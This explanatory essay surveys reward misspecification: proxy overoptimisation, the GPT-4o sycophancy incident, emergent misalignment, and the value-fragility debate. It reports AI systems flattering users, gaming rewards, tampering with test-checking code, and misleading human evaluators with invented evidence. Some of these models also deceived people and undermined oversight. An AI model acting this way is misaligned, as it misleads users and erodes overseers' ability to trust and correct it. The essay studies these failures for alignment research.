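*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. More data therefore allows more optimisation, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

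Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. But for the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with actual policy training for future work.

In both studies, the judge is correct by definition, but human raters can reward the wrong thing, as happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The raters preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters in a hurry chose summaries that copied, because copying is quick to check.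 Copying also improved accuracy, with 29 of 30 news summaries accurate after training, compared with six of 30 before.

### Attributes that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective leaves out something people care about. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. The designer can include only some of these attributes in the objective.

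One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The system raises the first pair at the expense of the second. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But raising revenue and engagement further still improves the objective, so the system stops only when they reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

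Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score. This holds however good the optimisation method is.

They also prove that the total value can fall below any chosen level, but only under stronger assumptions. The objective must stay fixed while the system optimises it as far as possible. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. An omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the example above, pushing diversity below zero would free no resources, so the loss stops at 14.1.

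The result concerns objectives that leave attributes out entirely, and wrong weights can do far less damage. If the content system's objective included all four attributes but gave diversity and well-being only 90% of their proper weight, the total would end at 19.97 instead of 20. At half their proper weight, it would be 18.97.

### Harm that appears abruptly

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin treatment. They trained agents of different sizes on each wrong reward and scored them on the intended one. Larger agents scored lower on the intended reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the score fell sharply once the agents passed a certain size.

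In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept the motorway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

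A small difference in reward can cause this sudden change. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and another is about to join. If it merges, the 20 slow from 30 to 27 metres per second and it drives at 24, so the average speed is 26.9. If it stops, the average is 28.6. An agent that has learned to merge but not to stop looks well behaved. Once it finds that stopping raises the reward by 1.7, or about 6%, training favours stopping every time, and the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

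Giving a consideration too little weight lowered the true reward in only one of four cases, while replacing or omitting a consideration lowered it in three of four. The remaining error, measuring speed only near the junction, also lowered it. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the content example. But in the video game, a wrong weight that did no harm as agents got larger did reduce the true reward when they were trained for longer.

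The figure of five out of nine may overstate the harm, because it depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the agent minimised the patient's health risk, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the treatment cost more. Some patients would prefer the agent's choice. In the epidemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. These agents did badly only on political cost, which was missing from the reward they were trained on.

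The wrong reward was positively correlated with the right one in most cases, including some in which the agent exploited the difference, so checking whether the two usually agree would not have revealed most of the problems. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each of their detectors performed at or near chance on at least one task.

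Greater capability doesn't always make a wrong objective more harmful. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also similar. But they tested only two sizes, and both models could already write well when training began. Pan and colleagues' agents had to learn their tasks from the reward, so a larger network could more easily change which strategies they found.

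### When a small error stays small

An error in the objective does little harm if the best behaviour under the wrong objective is close to the best behaviour under the right one. This is true of the content system when its weights are slightly wrong. Because the limit is on squares, each further increase in an attribute uses up more of the limit than the last, so maximising the objective doesn't push any attribute to an extreme.

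In other tasks, a small error changes the best behaviour completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an example in which an agent gets a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards its real goal. Suppose a delivery robot should earn 100 points for each parcel, and a round trip takes 1,000 minutes. Its designers add five points for every minute at the loading dock, because it has to go there first. Delivering parcels earns roughly 0.1 points a minute and standing at the dock earns five, so the robot stays at the dock and never delivers anything, even though the added reward is only a twentieth of the reward for a parcel.

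As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, a related 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy shows that an agent optimising such an objective over a large space of possible outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. Both results are proofs about simplified models, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Weak optimisation limits the harm from these errors. A robot that had practised little might never discover the advantage of standing still. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, where d measures distance from the starting model, the harmful term grows with d² and the useful one with d, so the first steps away from that model are the safest.

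A strong KL penalty has a similar effect. With the reversed reward, the explicit text reached a probability of 99.6% at β = 0.5. It would reach 60% at β = 1, 11% at β = 2 and 2.7% at β = 5. But the penalty also weakens a correct reward. With the right sign, training lowers the explicit text's probability from 1% to one in two million at β = 0.5, but only to about 0.4% at β = 5.

The size of the proxy's largest mistakes matters too. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the true reward on average, by

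Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

for each extra point. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The same holds approximately if the noise always stays within a narrow range. Since the true reward in their experiments eventually fell, the proxies must have made mistakes of a different kind.

Rare but huge errors in a proxy can undo the benefit of selecting answers by their proxy score. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy score matches quality exactly, except that one answer in 10,000 is overrated by a random amount between 20 and 1,000. The best-scoring of ten answers is then about 1.5 points better than average, because the ten seldom include an overrated one. Among 60,000 answers there are usually about six overrated ones, and the most overrated gets the highest score. Its expected quality is only average,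 so the 1.5-point gain is lost. If the overrated answers were mainly bad ones, the result would be worse than average.

The true reward may also have rare extreme values, and a KL penalty gives little protection against them. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at a KL divergence of K from the starting model can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). The same argument with the signs reversed limits the loss to the same amount. But the limit on the loss fails if a few outputs are disastrous. A model can raise the probability of a disastrous output from one in a million to one in a hundred at a KL divergence of only about 0.08, far below the target of 10 in the run that produced cheerful continuations.

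Designers can also replace the objective before the system has optimised it too far. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model after each of k equal stages would add b d log k to the final true reward. This assumes that their formula holds at every stage, which they did not test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the content system's designers could keep improving the total by regularly updating the objective to include the attributes that matter most at the time. Their proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and that the designers remain able to change the objective or switch the system off.

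## How far an error in the objective spreads in language models

A language model uses the same weights to answer every kind of question, so training that changes its answers about cars can change its answers about money or politics, even if nobody scored those answers. Some mistakes in the reward have changed behaviour well outside the task being rewarded. Yet in some experiments, completely wrong rewards did no visible harm.

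### A reward that favoured goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins in its metaphors unusually often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit did not seem alarming at first, and nobody looked for its origin until GPT-5.4 made it more obvious a few months later.

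Most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, which had instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions could explain part of this difference, but OpenAI also had a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. When its staff compared answers to the same task, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI does not explain why the reward gave these answers higher scores.

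The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it didn't have them. For example, if mentions doubled from 80 to 160 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might also double from one to two per 10,000 other answers. Most mentions would still be in Nerdy answers.

Fine-tuning on a model's own answers can make such a habit more common in later models. Developers often save good answers from reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. If the reward makes mentions of goblins more common, more of the saved answers contain them, and the next model learns to mention goblins before any reward applies. If each round tripled the rate, a word that started in one answer per 10,000 would appear in 27 per 10,000 after three rounds.

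OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and others with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of these creatures.

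The figure of speech this error produced spread to other settings and to a later model, but it was harmless. The account comes from the developer and gives relative increases rather than the share of answers affected. It also doesn't separate the effect of the shared weights from that of the reused answers.

### Too much weight on users' approval

A year earlier, OpenAI had made a mistake with a reward that applied to all conversations. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

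The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

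A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 8. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main reward 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 8 − 3w

flattering: 6 + 2w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. If two separate changes each add 0.25 to the weight on approval, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead, 7.25 to 6.5. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, 7 to 6.5, and training then makes flattery more common in every conversation with scores like these.

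The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The trial judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward also used, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased people too much.

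By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's general instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The error was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the old weights. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the new reward while keeping the other changes.

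### Insecure code and malicious answers

Training for the sycophantic update scored the behaviour that went wrong, whereas in emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

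Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

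A wrong reward can have the same effect as wrong examples. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. Because a reward contains far less information than thousands of written answers, they suspect that the model already represented something like general malice, which training only had to strengthen.

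They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active mainly on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers. Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious one lowers the loss by making the bad training answers more probable, but it also makes the model behave badly elsewhere.

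Probability theory roughly illustrates why a few examples could have such a broad effect. Suppose a helpful character has a starting probability of 99.9% and writes insecure code 1% of the time, while a malicious one has a starting probability of 0.1% and writes it 90% of the time. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90, so after two programs its probability is about 89%. Training similarly favours whatever already makes the examples likely, though it does not literally do this calculation.

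The effect depends on how much of the data is bad. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas the programming data had to be 75% insecure. With 5% bad data, the malicious feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their test.

Wrong answers may be only part of the cause of broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers made the models more misaligned, but even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment. One possible reason is that any further training can make a model forget part of its safety training. The effect also varied by question, and a misaligned model's harmlessness score was only 73 for some questions but 99 for others.

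### When cheating on tests generalises

Developers rarely reward insecure code deliberately, but they do reward programs for passing tests. A model may then learn to cheat on the tests instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues tested whether reward hacking also leads to broader misalignment by studying a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The model showed 0% misalignment on their main test, but it deceived people, made up facts and undermined human oversight more often. The error therefore spread, but mostly to behaviour that resembled cheating.

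In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a puzzle in which a model can either find the right arithmetic or tamper with the program that checks it. They could measure cheating exactly because they could check the arithmetic separately. They fine-tuned models on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. When as little as 1% of the examples involved cheating, the models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other tasks. As with the goblins, a later reward could amplify a habit learned from supervised examples.

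In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question in training that resembled the company's production runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) later used prompts from that study in experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. It used 103 programming problems whose tests accepted only wrong answers, so only cheating earned the reward. For comparison, other runs used a version in which cheating was impossible.

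If cheating spreads because the model associates it with a bad character, changing that association might stop the spread. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested this idea by training some of the models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This did not protect them from emergent misalignment. The experiment is an extreme case, because ordinary training usually gives some reward for honest work.

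### Wrong rewards that raised mathematics scores

A wrong reward can also appear to help as much as a right one. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, first rewarding correct answers and then replacing that reward with worse ones. A random reward gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. An "incorrect" reward gave 1 only to answers that matched a particular wrong answer.

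Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points. The incorrect reward raised it by 24.1 points and the random one by 21.4. Results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Score before training | Answers containing Python code | Effect of incorrect or random rewards |
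|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | Large gains from both |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | Clear gain from the incorrect reward |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | None | Almost no change |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | None | Little gain, or a decline |

The incorrect reward went to the wrong answers that the model itself had given most often. Many of these were close to the right answers, so mostly sound reasoning with a slip at the end could still earn the reward. By contrast, the reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019 consistently favoured the text that raters were supposed to like least.

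The random reward is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When rewards are random, a good answer's reward is as likely to be above the average as below it, so the updates that make the answer more likely and those that make it less likely should cancel out.

The upward and downward pushes do not quite cancel, because GRPO limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches it at 2.4%, after which further upward pushes have no effect but downward ones still do. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 102%. The limit therefore blocks upward pushes on unlikely tokens but not on likely ones, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do.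 When Shao and colleagues switched the limit off, the steady improvement disappeared, though some runs still got better or worse by chance.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right with code and 28.0% without. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this would have raised the score to only about 59%. The score reached about 71%, so accuracy must also have risen with code, without code, or both. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one possible reason.

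Making the models begin their answers with a statement that they would use Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. A reward that strengthens an existing habit helps only if that habit works well for the model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes another explanation, data contamination. The Qwen2.5 models may have seen the test problems during pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning might then bring out the memorised answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the incorrect and random rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, every reward other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

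*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes changes inside Qwen2.5 that it interprets as a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it needs to prove. Simple memorisation also cannot explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems probably did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and suggests that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads probability across tokens.

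Both explanations imply that training brought out something the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues say in the 2026 revision of their paper that such gains do not reflect a real improvement in ability. The results are therefore weak evidence that training can correct a bad reward, but they show that a reward can be completely uninformative without pushing a model towards anything harmful.

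### A disputed experiment on persuasive wrong answers

A reward based on human approval might teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

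The evaluators approved more of the output after training, although it was hardly more correct. They accepted more wrong answers too:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that the models had learned to invent convincing evidence for their answers about the stories and to write less readable programs that still passed simple tests. They presented this as a result of standard training, whereas other experiments deliberately include a flaw for models to exploit. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

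Critics who reran the code concluded that the training was not standard. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model, which made most questions impossible to answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. In the critics' runs with this setup, the model learned to choose the same option almost every time and defend it.

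The critics then used a model that could read whole stories, gave the full text to both it and the general reward model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training as it had in the original experiment. The missing text explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all. The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators, so they have not shown that the effect on people would disappear.

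The original researchers replied that many training programs shorten texts, and that real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents. But a hurried evaluator can still look up a suspicious quotation, whereas these reward models had nothing to check it against. The published percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. The critics accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and the GPT-4o update shows that this incentive can affect a product. In this experiment, a data-handling mistake seems to have made a moderately flawed objective much worse, because the model could no longer earn rewards by reading the story.

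### What keeps an error local

An error in the reward can spread if training is underspecified. If every example of bad advice is about cars, a model could learn a narrow solution, "give bad advice about cars", or a general one, "give bad advice". Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. They tried several learning rate schedules on risky financial advice, hoping that one would lead to the narrow solution. None produced a model that had learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

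Adding ordinary examples from other subjects to the training data can separate the two solutions, because a model that gives bad advice about everything will do badly on those examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, and it gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, although the same bad advice had caused broad misalignment in earlier work. Correct answers within the same subject may help less, since Wang and colleagues still found mild misalignment when three-quarters of the health answers were right. But the two experiments used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

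Similarity between tasks also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal responses to the training questions with its responses to other questions. The more these responses overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. This might help developers predict where an error will spread, but the relationship is only a correlation.

Developers can also limit the spread by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. Suppose the training answers happen to be in Spanish. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the prompt says "always answer in Spanish", the probability may already be 95%, so the loss is about 0.05 and training changes the model little. When developers later remove the instruction, the model should mostly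 answer in its usual language. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) gives this explanation and supports it with measurements of the model's probabilities. Its experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and using the technique against Spanish also changed how much the models learned to write in capitals, for unclear reasons.

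Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), found that prompts work better if they bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training. A drawback it identifies is that the skills developers want, like the behaviour they don't, may carry over only partly from the special prompt to ordinary ones. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name, so OpenAI could have used the technique against goblins only after noticing them.

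Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse once detected. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained even after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the retraining had reduced its malicious answers without fully removing the tendency that caused them.

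## Whether errors in learned values would resemble errors in learned faces

Programs can generate convincing portraits although nobody has written down an exact definition of a face. The portraits contain small mistakes but still look like people. If a future AI learned human values equally well and then acted on them, its small mistakes might produce a slightly flawed world, though Yudkowsky expects them to produce a world with almost nothing good in it.

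### Losing one value out of many

Yudkowsky set out this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or friendship, but did not care whether the discoveries and friends were real, would spend eternity in a pleasant illusion. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

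He claims that several omissions would be fatal, not that every one would. He also rejects the idea that any intelligent being would eventually get bored. An efficient agent explores only as long as exploring is likely to be worthwhile, then keeps using the best option it has found. He thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution, so other minds need not share it.

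His examples work because the values in them seem to multiply rather than add. Suppose a future scores 8 out of 10 for enjoyment and 8 for variety, and an AI that ignores variety changes these scores to 10 and 0. The total value falls from 64 to 0 if the scores multiply, but only from 16 to 10 if they add. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content system added its four attributes together, so it still had 14.1 of a possible 20 points after two of them had fallen to zero.

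Yudkowsky has also claimed, more broadly, that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this claim in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The claim covers small errors of every kind, not just omissions, and the thought experiments about boredom and illusion do little to support it.

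### Learned faces have noses

Katja Grace of AI Impacts raised this objection in 2019, and again in 2022 in the organisation's list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk. She wrote that one could argue faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks typical. But programs that learn faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. People forget items when they write a list, whereas a nose appears in almost every example a program learns from. Grace therefore guessed that learned values, though somewhat wrong, would be much less destructive than values somebody had tried to write down.

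She also thought the fragility argument assumes a sudden takeover by an AI whose values never change. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence.

The faults in StyleGAN's portraits partly support her. Viewers could easily ignore the small droplets and the teeth that didn't turn with the head, but about one picture in a thousand was severely corrupted. That rate is tolerable for portraits, because a user can delete a bad one, but it would not be for decisions that nobody can reverse.

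People can also judge a portrait completely by looking at it, which is not true of most plans. For example, if an AI's task is to keep a diamond safe in a vault, the camera image looks the same whether the diamond is there or a thief has put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Training on human judgements of that image would reward both outcomes equally.

### Soares and the most face-like image

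Nate Soares replied that he would be impressed when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An image generator samples, so it produces common kinds of face often and rare kinds rarely, whereas an AI that chooses the plan with the highest score maximises. His point is that a model can be accurate enough for sampling even if its highest-scoring output looks nothing like a face.

In a GAN, the generator makes the pictures Grace had in mind, but the discriminator comes closer to measuring how face-like a picture is. Grace's defenders pointed out that people don't normally search for the picture a discriminator scores highest. Those who disagreed with her answered that reinforcement learning involves a similar search. In one common design, an "actor" network chooses actions and a "critic" network estimates how good the results will be. If the critic stops receiving new rewards while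 the actor keeps training, the actor can learn to choose actions that the critic overrates.

### What maximising does to images

Researchers can find an image that a classifier scores highly by keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels:

x ← x + η ∇s(x)

Here x is the image, s is the classifier's score for a class such as "cat", and the gradient is with respect to the pixels. Without further constraints, the resulting image usually looks like noise or a dense pattern of fine lines, even though the classifier gives "cat" a probability close to 1.

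A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.01, up or down at random, typically alters the score by about 0.04. If each number is instead changed by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the score, the score rises by about 15. Both altered pictures look almost the same as the original. Testing the classifier on randomly altered pictures would therefore not reveal how far a deliberate search could push its score.

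This is good evidence for Soares's claim that typical outputs reveal little about the maximum. It is weaker evidence about how well networks can learn a concept, because an ordinary classifier is trained only to tell real photographs apart, not to recognise noise. If engineers also train a classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels, the images that maximise its score look much more like the intended object. The gap between typical and maximal images therefore depends partly on training.

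### What maximising does to text

Language models show a similar effect. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable continuation of a text often produced bland, repetitive passages, while sampling with the least likely tokens excluded produced much more natural ones. The repetition occurs partly because each time a phrase is repeated, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

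But the most probable text can be strange even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so a typical result has about 60 heads, and 100 heads almost never occurs. The most probable sequence is atypical even though the model of the coin is correct. Similarly, the most probable sentence is usually duller than what people write.

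The text result therefore supports Soares less than it first appears to. Probability does not measure how good a text is, so maximising it is more like pursuing the wrong objective than pursuing a slightly inaccurate version of the right one.

Ordinary chatbots and image generators sample, and they rarely show these failures. Other methods fall between sampling and maximising. Many image generators have a guidance setting that makes pictures match the prompt more closely, and at high values the pictures tend to become garish and unnatural. In reinforcement learning, a strong KL penalty keeps a model close to ordinary sampling, while a very weak one lets it become almost a maximiser. Language models optimised too far against a reward model already get worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent, so Soares's comparison isn't purely hypothetical. How well the comparison describes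 a future AI depends on how strongly developers optimise that AI.

### Whether networks share human notions of similarity

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Grace that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until somebody specifies how to measure distance. Two descriptions of a good future may seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in a network's internal representation, or the reverse. He argued that under many mathematically simple measures, a small error does ruin the outcome.

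Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning is good at learning suitable measures. Simple hand-written rules for recognising objects or speech would be fragile too, yet networks do both tasks well. He blamed strange failures in image recognition on poor data. He thought a network that could also touch and hear things, and see how they respond to its actions, should learn roughly the same concept of a tree that people have.

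Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values. Trees are physical objects, and knowing about them helps a network predict what it will see. Values apply even to situations that never arise, and in principle a network could predict the world without treating anything in it as having goals. People also agree far more about what counts as a tree than about what is good. Shah replied that he wanted an AI that tries to help, not one that works out human values and maximises them. A personal assistant can help without a complete theory of the employer's values. Wentworth thought that helping still required a precise notion of what somebody wants.

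The performance of language models has since supported Shah's side of the argument about concepts. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the central problem as one of communication, arguing that no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category such as "good". Current models handle such categories much better than that passage suggests. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected a powerful AI to understand people, and that the hard part is making it care while its developers can still shape its goals. Describing human values accurately shows that a model has learned them, but not that it will act on them.

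Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they were answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen. Wentworth wanted to know what developers could verify, and he considered an unverified system useless for safety. Another participant objected that the aim is to save the world, and verification is only one way to do that. Wentworth replied by comparing the developers to engineers planning the world's largest bridge. An assistant has studied millions of existing bridges and concludes that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand. Wentworth would still refuse to build it without a simulation, because data about smaller bridges leave too much uncertainty about one far outside their range.

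The analogy is convincing as an argument about when to start building, but it gives no reason to think Shah's prediction is wrong, since an unverified bridge may be sound. It also assumes a reliable simulation, and nobody yet has an equivalent for an AI's goals.

### Fragility as a measure of sensitivity

Alex Turner, reviewing the debate, argued that whether value is fragile is a badly posed question. In his view, fragility is how sensitive the final outcome is to a change in the motives of whoever shapes it, so the answer depends on which changes one considers and on what happens afterwards. Given the same error, someone who imagines a single AI that maximises a fixed goal and quickly takes over will call value fragile, while someone who expects many weaker systems under continuing human control may disagree.

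Wentworth preferred to separate the error from the story about how AI develops, and he sketched a simple model. Let u be the true value of the world and let x* be the best possible state. Close to x*, moving a distance δ in one direction changes the value by approximately

u(x* + δ) − u(x*) ≈ −½kδ²

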